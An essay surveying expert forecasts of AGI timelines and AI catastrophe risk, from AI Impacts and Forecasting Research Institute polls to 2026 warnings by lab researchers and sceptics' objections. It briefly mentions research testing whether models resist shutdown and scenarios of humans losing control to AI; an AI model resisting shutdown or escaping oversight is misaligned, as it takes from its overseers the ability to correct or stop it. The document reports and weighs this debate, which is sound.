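In 2024, the forecast dates for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people and for machines doing every job were 56 years apart. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey could not fully explain the gap. The job date also moved later between 2016 and 2022 before it moved earlier, so quoting only the task date makes the change in opinion look simpler than it was.

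The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found other contradictions in the 2023 answers. Respondents gave only a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people two years after overtaking them at everything, which he thought made no sense. He is probably right that many respondents had not thought their answers through. The extinction estimates look more consistent. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two of four questions about such outcomes, and in 2023 three of the four had a median of 5% and the other 10%. These estimates can still be wrong, since nobody has a record of past extinctions to learn from.

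The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and of forecasters with good track records, once misworded one of its own results. It had asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different, because an expert could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

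In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, using a demanding definition. Among those who assumed it would happen before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median forecaster 2047. The forecasters also expected faster progress than the experts on nearer-term questions. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the forecasters expected AI to succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

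"Catastrophe" is no more precise a term than "AGI". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk, and for 18 of them put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more if nothing changed. But the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher bar when it asked about an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article about the institute's work concluded that AI would probably not kill everyone but that the odds were still worrying.

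For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, published in November 2026, researchers put AI Impacts' extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. They warned that the models were probably repeating expert polls from their training data, so the models' agreement with the human median in the latest survey does not confirm it.

### What became of the panel's doubts

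In 2009, Horvitz's panel had wanted to reassure the public. Five years later, in the memo for Stanford's hundred-year study, Horvitz treated loss of control as an open question. He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen, and what could make it less likely. He allowed for a slow, "insidious" path as well as a fast one. But he expected the harm from delays in using AI, in medicine for example, to continue to outweigh the concerns. He also thought people's anxieties deserved an answer even if unfounded, and that research could provide one by showing either that the feared outcome was infeasible or how to prevent it.

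At about the same time, Selman told an audience that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds since the panel met. The main reason he gave was that machines were starting to see and hear, which removed an obstacle that had held the field back for decades.

Selman saw no agreement on what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technology, such as face recognition, which was already in use. He preferred to build in safeguards, including separate AI programs to monitor a running system.

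Russell and colleagues presented their research agenda, first published in AAAI's own magazine in 2015, as a natural continuation of the panel's work. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it. Their case for long-term research was deliberately modest. They noted that people insure their homes without expecting a fire, and that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. People could therefore sign the letter without believing that a takeover was likely, which is probably one reason so many did.

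Oren Etzioni, another member of the panel, remained unconvinced. In 2016 he asked fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, 80 of them replied, or 41% of those he asked. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it later than that, and 25% thought it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that experts did not regard superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell correctly objected that he had asked only about dates, and that a person can expect a danger in 30 years and want to prepare now. In 2020 Etzioni named several early warnings that would worry him, including programs that formulate their own learning problems. AI agents now do enough AI research to make that one much less remote.

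Andrew Ng, who also sat on the panel, said in 2015 that he worried about evil killer robots about as much as he worried about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 he accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to win laws that would hurt their open-source competitors. The companies may well have had that motive, but it cannot explain why university researchers, or employees who had resigned from these companies, shared the fear.

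AAAI convened another presidential panel in 2024, this one on the future of AI research. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that its 24 members also drew on a survey of 475 people, two-thirds of them academics. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the most capable systems of 2026 existed, but their answers show that a researcher can take AI risk seriously, as many academics did by then, and still doubt the companies' route to AGI.

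### The warnings of 2026

In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant ways. Experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. The report reviewed research rather than polling experts, and it came out before the Hugging Face attack, after which public warnings became much sharper.

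Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September and said the two companies were racing to build systems they could not fully control. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping Anthropic's systems in line with human values, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

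Some figures were much higher. The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) record about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Irving's figure had no date attached, while Williams meant the next three years, and only if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown, so averaging these figures with Hubinger's would be meaningless.

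Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, the nonprofit that had tested whether models resist shutdown. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. A Czech report on the series, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, notes that Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and that safety researchers are over-represented. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* raises the same problem about polls of people who lead safety organisations, arguing that few would have taken the job if they thought the risk was small. The interviews are good evidence that serious people inside the companies are frightened, but they cannot show how many are.

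In July the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). More than 1,250 AI researchers and executives, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* says they begged the US government to slow AI down. The passages it quotes are more cautious, saying that society "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the tools to slow the whole field deliberately, which a researcher could endorse without wanting to slow down yet.

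On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he called for coordination between companies on the pace of progress, global cooperation, and outside evaluators inside AI companies, a step to which he committed Anthropic whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. A few days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called racing ahead at all costs absurd. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes his post and describes leaders who believe they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or other institutions to restrain everyone.

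Irving thought Amodei's proposals were too weak, arguing that companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop. That is a fair challenge to anyone who believes there is a 10% risk of extinction. The companies' best answer is that less careful rivals would carry on. This is true, but the same argument would justify almost anything a slightly more careful company wanted to do. An international agreement would remove the excuse, though an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought it could be harder to reach than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

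### Those who remain unconvinced

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction are not scientific because nobody can test them. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, disputes one proposed route to extinction, the creation of a deadly virus. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making such a virus to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. He says that if it were easy, designing drugs would be easy too.

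Khlaaf's objection is strongest against forecasts that give only a percentage. Forecasters can partly answer her by also predicting earlier steps, as Cotra did with her forecast about hidden groups of agents. Xing gives a good reason to doubt that a machine could quickly kill everyone with a virus, but his argument doesn't apply to scenarios in which people lose control and survive.

The best-known sceptics question whether current technology can reach human-level intelligence more than they question the danger. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, still held in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to it, according to the French magazine Alliancy. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported the same month that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disputed that OpenAI's newest model was artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Star's *Firms and researchers at odds over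 superhuman AI* (2025) found that many academics had long regarded such claims as marketing. People who doubt claims about AGI may still support controls on AI. Marcus, for example, signed the 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

A newer poll shows that researchers are still divided. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 of them between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. About a quarter thought AI could already improve itself. But 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad, and most saw the main dangers in how people would use it.

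According to the Romanian report, almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, probably writing about the same poll, says that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Both can be true, because the second figure also counts those who wanted to stop development, but each figure alone gives a different impression of where the majority stood.

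In November the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that, before 2050, AI would cause human extinction or a comparable and permanent loss of control over the future. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave the highest estimates, 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group thought nobody yet knew enough to give a number.
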